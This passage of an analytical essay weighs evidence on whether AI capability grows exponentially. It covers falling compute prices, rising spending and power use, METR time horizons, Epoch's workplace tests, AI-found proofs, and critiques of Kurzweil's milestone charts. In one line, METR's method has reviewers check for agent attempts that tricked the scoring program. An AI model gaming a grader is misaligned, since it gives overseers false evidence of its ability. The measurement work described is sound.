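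*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a far slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 listed prices with benchmark scores and estimated that the price of AI of a given quality roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models write much more text for each task. The estimated rate of decline is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu dropped benchmarks flagged for contamination (models may have seen the questions in training), the annual rate changed by two thirds, though the ranking of models barely changed.

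The two studies probably differ mainly because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that could do the job, while Zhu followed prices across the whole market. The cheapest capable model is the better guide to what machines can do at a given cost, but customers who always buy the newest model may well see no savings.

### Money, electricity and chips

Kevin Kelly's complaint, that the exponential growth is all in the resources going into AI, applies to most of these figures, especially those for training. The cost of training the largest models has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in computing used for training. The periods don't match exactly, but on these numbers about three quarters of the doublings came from spending more money and the rest from better chips.

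Spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The companies that own most of the data centers have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. If total AI investment grew that fast, it would pass 10% of world output in about five years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

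Electricity use rises with spending, because the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly constant. AI data centers now draw tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares with New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading machines had doubled every year. If that continued until June 2030, the largest would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, almost half the peak demand of the Netherlands.

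Chip production also has bottlenecks. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. High-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from three firms, was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, even though new chips did more work per dollar.

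Published estimates put the likely slowdown between about 2027 and the early 2030s:

- **Training time.** Developers have lengthened training runs by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than nine months don't pay, a limit that developers will reach around 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth, though companies could compensate by using more chips at once.
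- **Share of the world's chips.** OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as total production.
- **Size of a training run.** Epoch AI judged in 2024 that runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach that size in less than four years, around early 2029.

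Epoch AI is not entirely consistent about whether the growth of computing will continue. In its overview of trends, it expects them to continue through 2030, but in its analysis of the leading companies, it calls the growth of computing unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The second judgment is better argued. Once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of computing, quadrupling their computing every year would require investment to more than double annually from perhaps $1 trillion, and only an economy growing dramatically faster because of AI could pay for that.

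Tyler could answer that money is part of the loop too. Companies sell access to their models and use the revenue to buy more chips, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This feedback is real, but so far much of the money for hardware has come from investors and the profits of older businesses, in the expectation of later returns.

If spending stopped growing, the world's total computing power would still grow. At the recent rate of improvement, the same budget would buy 49% more computing each year, and growth in the total would gradually slow toward that rate. The total would then double about every 1.7 years instead of every eight months, which is still slightly faster than the two-year doubling in Moore's revised law.

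## What AI systems can do, measured against people

Cheaper computing supports the trajectory argument only if it makes machines more capable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, introduced the best-known measure of their capability, the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR found that task length predicts very well whether an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools, will succeed. It suggested that this was because agents usually had the skills for each step but struggled to carry out many steps in sequence.

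The chart of time horizons soon became standard evidence for people who expect AI to overtake us. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." It has an advantage over the other proxies because a time horizon is by definition a comparison with people. Brain mass, for example, has no fixed relation to what its owner can do.

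### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, 228 of them as of January 2026. Each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience do the tasks as fast as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, by which one hour and four hours average to two.
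3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for attempts in which it tricked the scoring program.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. The time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

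ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

- p is the agent's chance of success.
- t is the human time, here in minutes.
- α is higher for more capable agents.
- β reflects how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

Suppose the best fit for some agent is α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. The formula then predicts:

| Human time | α − β × log₂(t) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 64 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
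| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | −0.6 | 35% |
| 1,024 minutes (17 hours) | −1.8 | 14% |

At a 50% success rate, the left side of the formula is zero, so log₂(t) = 4.2 ÷ 0.6 = 7 and the time horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same curve crosses 80% at 26 minutes, so despite a horizon of over two hours, this agent fails about one in five tasks that take a person 26 minutes.

The measure refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of a given length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also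 excludes work that can be split up, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

### How fast horizons have grown

In the first study, which covered models from 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. These are some of the revised estimates:

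| System | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports its main figures: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months.

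The doubling times of seven, four and 3.6 months make the acceleration look smoother than it was, because they cover different years and different tasks. For the whole period since 2019, METR's January revision still gave a doubling time of seven months. The original tasks alone are better evidence of acceleration, with a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. Growth seems to have sped up around 2024, roughly when Epoch AI's index of test scores also began to climb faster.

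There is little sign that growth has kept speeding up since. With the January tasks, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days (2.9 months), shorter than November's figure of 3.6 months. Hyperbolic growth would require the doubling time to keep shrinking. METR tried fitting a hyperbola to the data up to March 2025, but an exponential fitted much better.

Whether this is exponential growth in ability depends on the unit, as it did with Kurzweil's levels. In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount, β, to α, so exponential growth in the horizon is linear growth in α. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims of exponential improvement require a scale on which every step up is an equal improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has such a scale.

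Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found direct evidence that it doesn't. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their progress in those two years was less impressive than the chart suggests. Above 30 minutes, each doubling does seem to add about the same difficulty, which makes the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet more trustworthy. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

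### How solid the numbers are

The estimates are weakest for long tasks, which now matter most. METR's January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of all tasks in the set lack valid human times. In May 2026, METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours measured with those tasks was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them, because finding several engineers who will each spend weeks on a test is slow and expensive. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is therefore much less certain than GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes.

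The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these problems matter by allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

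The doubling time should be more reliable. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but each would still be the same multiple of the one before. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning its strongest people to the hardest tasks, though nobody outside METR can check this. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

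Growth matters more to the trajectory argument than the exact horizon of any one model, so these results help its defenders. But we cannot learn from the reanalysis whether METR's tasks resemble the work that people do.

METR doubts that its results carry over to most jobs. Its tasks are self-contained, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations and knowledge of local practices. The people METR timed also lacked this background, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who needs longer than someone familiar with the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the result as a whole instead of running an automatic test, which code can pass even if it is too badly organized to use.

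### Work that no program can score

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The results did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Still, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

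OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its own researchers hand over to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated how often agents finished such tasks without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models are only part of the explanation. They may have learned which tasks agents handle well, which would raise the success rate, or started giving agents harder ones, which would lower it. Success depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running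 finished models).

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some tasks of that length and still fail, as in the October figures, at about two thirds of those that take a person most of one day. OpenAI also wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

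METR's formula can roughly convert these success rates into time horizons. If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 54 minutes in March to about 2.4 hours in October, doubling every five months, but the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and 17 minutes is well outside the range that OpenAI's figures cover. Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but this is weak evidence that they became dependable on short ones.

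Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project, which models had to complete to the standard expected of a person. It gives three reasons why benchmarks can mislead people about how well models would do a job. Benchmark designers often choose questions that separate new models from old ones, without considering a human standard. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train their models for the test.

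The best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available points. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. The two are almost level on Epoch's capabilities index, so the index did not reflect a difference that mattered a good deal in practice. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and reuse existing ideas, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings.

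These tasks come from a single small organization, whose staff both wrote the standard and did the grading. A score of 82% that falls short of the standard is also hard to interpret. The draft might need an hour of corrections, or it might contain a mistake so basic that an editor would have to start again. But this test comes closer than METR's to measuring whether a model could replace someone, and in November 2026 models could not replace people in these jobs.

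### Naam's case against the charts

The software engineer Ramez Naam used such data to dispute the charts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that benchmarks imply with those that OpenAI and Google observed internally, all at 80% success. Naam estimates a model's benchmark horizon by converting its score on Epoch's index into a METR time horizon.

For the same models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizons and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI soon takes over AI research, are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That implies an internal horizon of 12 minutes, close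 to the 17 minutes calculated above. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

Naam blames selection bias. Test designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than real work, even in computer science. METR would largely agree. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across the tasks that people are paid to do, so a 33-fold difference between a benchmark and office work is consistent with its explanations. Naam's title is therefore unfair to METR, whose chart is accurate about the tasks it covers. The criticism does apply to people who use the chart to predict when AI will do whole jobs.

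In an addendum, Naam addresses several replies from critics. One is that Epoch's index may be the wrong basis for the comparison, but a large gap remains without it. METR estimates that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about 40 hours, while OpenAI's delegated tasks imply a length of about 2.4 hours, 17 times less.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. Its model beat OpenAI's on Epoch's tasks, so this may be partly right, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how far ahead it is. Naam says Anthropic has not published comparable figures and calls that irresponsible.

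The most interesting reply is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible. METR's tasks have known solutions, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is in someone else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. In the worked example with a 128-minute horizon, this alone would cut the 80% horizon from 26 minutes to about 5. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a fivefold gap, but hardly a 33-fold one. They would reduce the 50% horizon much less, which may partly explain why the gap looks smaller there. Researchers' own projects fail too, so a fair comparison would need to include how often people succeed at the same tasks.

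A gap of this size is compatible with the trajectory argument if ability in real work is growing at a similar pace. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons in real work double every five months, as OpenAI's 50% figures suggest, they are about two years behind the benchmarks. But OpenAI's figures imply that its 80% horizon takes about 19 months to double, and at that pace the lag is eight years. Naam's evidence that reliable performance is improving slowly is therefore stronger evidence against the argument than the ratios in the headlines, but it covers only a few months at two companies, while the tasks were changing.

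### Proofs that no person had found

All these tests use work that people can already do, so even a perfect score would only show that machines had caught up with people. Solving an open problem in mathematics can show more, because no person has done it before.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly and have to be approximated. One such problem is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless P equals NP, which hardly any expert believes.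 According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, came in November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

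The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, which rules out an undetected sign error.

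These results are the best support so far for the premise that nothing stops the growth of machine intelligence at the human level. No human writing contained a proof of either conjecture, which counters the argument people could make before 2026 that language models can at most equal the people whose writing they learn from. AlphaGo Zero had already gone beyond human knowledge, but only in a game with a few fixed rules. Research mathematics is much closer than Go to what people mean by intelligence.

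It is less clear whether the models surpassed humanity as a whole. In one sense they did, since everyone who had ever worked on these problems had failed to solve them. But the models learned from those people's papers, which had made progress toward a solution. Genewein and colleagues also set a far more demanding standard for superintelligence, a comparison with tens of thousands of coordinated experts. No conjecture has ever had that many people working on it, so we don't know what they would have achieved. The published proofs also show only the models' successes. To compare the models fairly with mathematicians, we would need to know how many problems the models tried and failed to solve.

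### How much checkable answers explain

AI has done best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of answers without human help. This suits reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of its measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. A checker also helps after training, because a model can try many approaches and discard those that fail. By contrast, someone choosing a research topic or a business strategy may wait years to find out whether the choice was good, and even then may not know why.

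A checker cannot find a proof by itself, though. If a proof has 200 steps and there are ten options at each, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences, and no computer could test more than a negligible fraction of them. A model that finds the right one must have a good sense of which steps are worth trying, which mathematicians would call judgment. Models seem to lack judgment mostly in areas where they haven't had their mistakes corrected often enough to acquire it.

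Models are not equally good at all tasks whose results are easy to check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a mathematical version of Epoch's index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Performance evidently also depends on what developers choose to train for.

The main uncertainty is how far judgment learned on checkable problems carries over to problems that are hard to check. If it carries over well, machines will pass people on Epoch's and METR's open-ended tasks as they did in mathematics, but later, since progress on these tasks is slower. If it does not, machines may go on proving theorems that no person can prove while remaining mediocre at deciding which theorems are worth proving. The improvement in designing tests within a single year is weak evidence that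 judgment carries over, although developers may also have trained models on similar work. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish. Because the same difficulty in checking work slows both training and measurement, machines could pass people in such fields well before anyone could prove it.

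## Charts that join evolution, history and technology

Records of brain mass, chip speed and time horizons use different units, and none covers more than one stage of the history that Tyler describes. A single curve from the first cells to the computer has to be based on something that exists at every stage. Ray Kurzweil plots the time between important events. Two other charts use physical quantities. One plots the energy that flows through a system, and the other plots genome length.

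### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) explains why he expects biological evolution and technology to follow one curve. Evolution uses the methods it produced at one stage to create the next, so each stage goes faster. DNA gave cells a way to record the results of evolution's experiments, and those experiments eventually produced a species that could reason, had opposable thumbs and began to make tools. Kurzweil therefore regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution. As a process becomes more effective, it also attracts more resources, and he thinks this makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow exponentially. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually runs out of potential and a new method replaces it, a change he calls a paradigm shift.

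Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and predicted that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. That figure follows if the first decade runs at twice the year-2000 rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, which adds up to about 20,500 years. But nobody has a unit for measuring progress, so nobody can check whether the rate doubles.

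"Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), should supply the evidence. Its horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, and its vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The list of events starts with the origin of life, two billion years before the first complex cells. It continues through the Cambrian explosion, mammals, primates, upright walking, speech, farming, writing, printing and the telephone to the personal computer, which came 14 years before the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, and Kurzweil concludes that biological evolution led directly into technology without any break in the acceleration. However, like Moravec's milestones, the list follows our own ancestors.

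Piero Scaruffi (2018), in *The Accelerating Evolution of Machines*, objects to joining the two histories because machines improve only as long as people design them. Kurzweil could accept this, since his law requires only that each stage help to create the next. The objection works better against comparisons of speed. Kurzweil contrasts the most advanced mammals, whose brains gained about a cubic inch every 100,000 years, with computers, whose capacity doubled roughly every year. But that doubling depended on engineers whose brains had taken millions of years to evolve.

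### Why the line comes out straight

Suppose someone chooses four milestones that lie 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years in the past. The gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years, so each gap is half the age of the milestone before it. In logarithms:

log(gap) = log(age) + log(½)

This forms a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes, and so does any other constant ratio. If each milestone is a third as old as the one before, every gap is two thirds of the earlier milestone's age, and the line is slightly higher.

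A list of milestones could easily have such dates even if history never sped up. Suppose one important event happens every year, and its chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age. There are 100 events between 100 and 200 years ago and 200 events between 200 and 400 years ago, but each of the older ones has on average half the chance of being listed. The list will therefore contain about as many events from the second period as from the first, and as many again from 400 to 800 years ago. Its milestones thin out toward the past as in the example, so the chart shows an acceleration even though events happened at a constant rate.

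The logarithmic axes also make large departures from the line look small. Kurzweil's vertical axis covers about nine powers of ten, so if the line predicts a gap of 50 years and the actual gap is 10, the point is off the line by less than a tenth of the chart's height.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in notable events of the past 40,000 years, with the intervals between them shrinking toward zero within the next few decades. He was suspicious and asked whether the pattern was just a by-product of how people remember the past. An essay on the history of AI, *2006* (2007), proposes as a general rule that people and history books give the same amount of space to exponentially longer periods as they go further back. It adds that this may be why there have always been plenty of prophets who think the end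 is near.

If the rule is right, the chart would have looked the same in any century. Kevin Kelly makes this point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. If someone like Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, the line would have led to 1800. Events 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years before 1800 produce the same line as events at those intervals before today. Real acceleration could produce it too, so we can't tell from the chart whether history has sped up or moved at a constant pace.

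The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Drum extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that a line on a logarithmic time axis cannot be extended because the axis cannot go into the future. He said a forecast needs an ordinary time axis, like the one on his chart of how quickly people adopted telephones, television and cell phones. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil gave Kelly the same answer and said the milestone charts were meant only to show past acceleration.

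He is right about the axis. But under this answer, the chart is no longer a forecast and serves only as evidence that change has sped up. Fading memory can make change appear to have sped up even if it hasn't.

### Fifteen lists and one memory

Kurzweil responds to the charge that he chose convenient events by arguing that other people's lists give the same result. He plotted fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The dates vary, which makes the line thicker, but the trend is the same.

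The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected those lists, criticized Kurzweil's use of them in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006). He points out that all the data came from two of his own articles, which had warned that two of the lists were not independent. One had reached him without dates, so he supplied them himself. The other consisted of his own guesses, and the remaining twelve lists had heavily influenced both. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, the average of thirteen of the others. Another list was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the 20th century.

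That leaves twelve independent lists, which would be good evidence if their compilers had different biases. But all the compilers looked back from about the same date and relied on records that get sparser with age. Compilers who underrepresent the distant past in the same way will agree with one another, however many there are.

*Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence that separate sources can share such a bias. The study compared articles on the history of every UN member state in 30 languages. The articles concentrated on recent events, and the language editions agreed rather well on average. Some of this agreement may come from editors translating one another's work. Recent centuries may also deserve more space because more people lived in them, so the study doesn't prove that the emphasis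 is mistaken. It does show that many sources can agree while sharing a preference for the recent past.

Modis also combined the lists. He sorted 302 events into clusters and took the date of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28. Kurzweil reprinted the result as a cleaner version of his own chart. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives the dates, counted back from 2000, and from them we can work out each gap as a share of the milestone's age. These are some of them:

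| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complex cells | 2.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 52% |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| First primates | 55 million | 26.5 million | 48% |
| Modern humans | 106,000 | 70,200 | 66% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Radio, cars and airplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |

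The median of the 27 gaps is 51% of the age, and all but one lie between 35% and 75%. This almost exactly matches the invented example of 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years. The pattern is much more likely to come from the way people make lists than from a single process that governed the first stars, the first mammals and Greek democracy, and happened to reach its climax in the year the list ends. Modis's method probably contributed, since he sorted the events into time periods that get longer toward the past, which favors even spacing on a logarithmic axis.

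### Modis's own forecast

Modis's main criticism is that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, so the acceleration must eventually turn into a logistic curve. To find out when, he assumed that all the canonical milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. This makes the change inversely proportional to the gap between milestones, so a gap half as long counts as twice as much change, regardless of what happened in it.

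He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the same list of milestones. The exponential curve predicted the next milestones in 2009 and 2015, and one every six days by 2022. The logistic curve predicted them in 2033 and 2078. The exponential forecast clearly failed, but that doesn't show the logistic one is right, because both depend on the same list.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) repeated the exercise for the period since people first controlled fire. He counts AI as a milestone, dated 2023, and expects the next one of similar importance around 2050. He again concludes that complexity is peaking about now, and notes how closely the peak coincides with the lives of the baby boomers. The memory bias would lead us to expect a peak in the compiler's own lifetime. Of the study's 128 events, 25 came from ChatGPT, which was trained on the same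 kinds of books and articles, although Modis checked and edited those events.

Modis acknowledged this problem in an afterthought to his 2012 paper. He considers whether there has been any acceleration at all, and says that the fading of older events from collective memory would "suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". This is a better argument against Kurzweil's chart than the logistic curve is, and it applies equally to Modis's own chart.

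### Quantities that do not depend on memory

To avoid the flaw, researchers would have to define a quantity before looking at the dates and measure it the same way throughout. Missing records would make the result less precise, but people's opinions of an event's importance would no longer affect it. The price of computing meets this standard, but only for a little over a century. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson and the biologists Alexei Sharov and Richard Gordon tried to cover far longer periods.

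Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, uses energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. Stars and galaxies have values between 0.01 and 100 ergs per second per gram (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule), while plants and animals have values between 1,000 and 100,000. Chaisson treats the quantity as a measure of complexity and finds that it has risen over about 14 billion years, as stars, life and then societies appeared. For societies, he counts all the energy people use, including fuel. These are his estimates per person, with doubling times worked out from them:

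| Society | Years ago | Kilowatts per person | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australopithecines | 3 million | 0.1 | – |
| Hunter-gatherers | 300,000 | 0.2 | 2.7 million years |
| Farmers | 10,000 | 0.6 | 180,000 years |
| Early industrial societies | 200 | 1.6 | 7,000 years |
| World average today | 0 | 2.6 | 290 years |

Human energy use per person seems to have grown faster and faster over the long run. The figures are rough, but they are much better evidence of acceleration than any list of milestones, because an archaeologist who had never heard of the printing press could still estimate how much food and fuel people used.

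However, energy flow is a poor proxy for intelligence. A 60-watt incandescent light bulb that weighs 30 grams has more than a hundred times the energy rate density of a human brain. If engineers redesigned a chip to do the same work with half the power, its energy rate density would halve. Chaisson doesn't claim that the curve predicts the future, and says he is skeptical of forecasting because it involves so much guesswork. But he considers it inevitable that new forms of complexity will emerge, and thinks some may eventually supplant humanity.

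In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) measure the complexity of organisms by the length of their DNA, leaving out repeated stretches and those with no known genetic function. Total length would not work, because some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than people do. In their plot of the major groups of organisms by date of origin, functional DNA doubles about every 376 million years. They attribute this growth to feedback, since a larger genome has more genes that can be copied and adapted.

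Sharov and Gordon follow the line back to a single base pair, the smallest possible genome, and arrive at 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is only 4.5 billion years old, so they conclude that life began elsewhere. This assumes the pace held for more than five billion years from which we have no organisms to measure. Other biologists think the earliest evolution was unusually fast, in which case life need not be older than the Earth. Sharov and Gordon reply that it was probably slower, because early life lacked the molecular machinery that cells have now. The pace differs between groups even today. They estimate doubling times of 756 million years for bacteria and 1,080 million for archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, so the line follows the lineages that gained complexity fastest.

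Within DNA, they find at most a slight acceleration. When they add brains, language, books, computers and the internet, they estimate that human "functional complexity" now doubles about every 20 years, nearly 19 million times as fast as the genome grew. But because the 20-year figure no longer measures DNA, the two doubling times do not belong on one curve.

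## What a growth curve can and cannot predict

Even the best milestone chart depends on somebody's choice of events. With a quantity that has a proper unit and accurate records that nobody selected to suit a curve, extending the curve into the future still requires an assumption about its shape, because curves that fit the same past data can give very different predictions.

### Three equations

Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth differ in how fast a quantity grows, given how much of it there already is. Here N is the quantity and t is the time:

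| Curve | Growth per year | Amount at time t |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | r × N | N₀ × e^(rt) |
| Hyperbolic | a × N² | 1 ÷ (a × (T − t)) |
| Logistic | r × N × (1 − N ÷ K) | K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) |

In the exponential, N₀ is the starting amount and r is the growth rate. Each unit adds the same amount of growth regardless of how many there are, as when every bacterium in a dish divides once an hour. In the hyperbola, each unit adds more growth when there are more units, so doubling N quadruples the growth, and N reaches infinity at the date T. The constant a determines how fast N grows. In the logistic curve, growth slows as N approaches a ceiling, K, and m is the date when N reaches half of K.

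Suppose three quantities, one growing exponentially, one hyperbolically and one logistically, each double in the first ten years. The exponential one keeps doubling every ten years. The hyperbolic one takes five years for its second doubling and two and a half for its third, and reaches infinity 20 years after the start. The logistic one, if it starts at a tenth of its ceiling, takes 12 years for its second doubling and 22 for its third, and never completes a fourth.

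### A ceiling that the data cannot show

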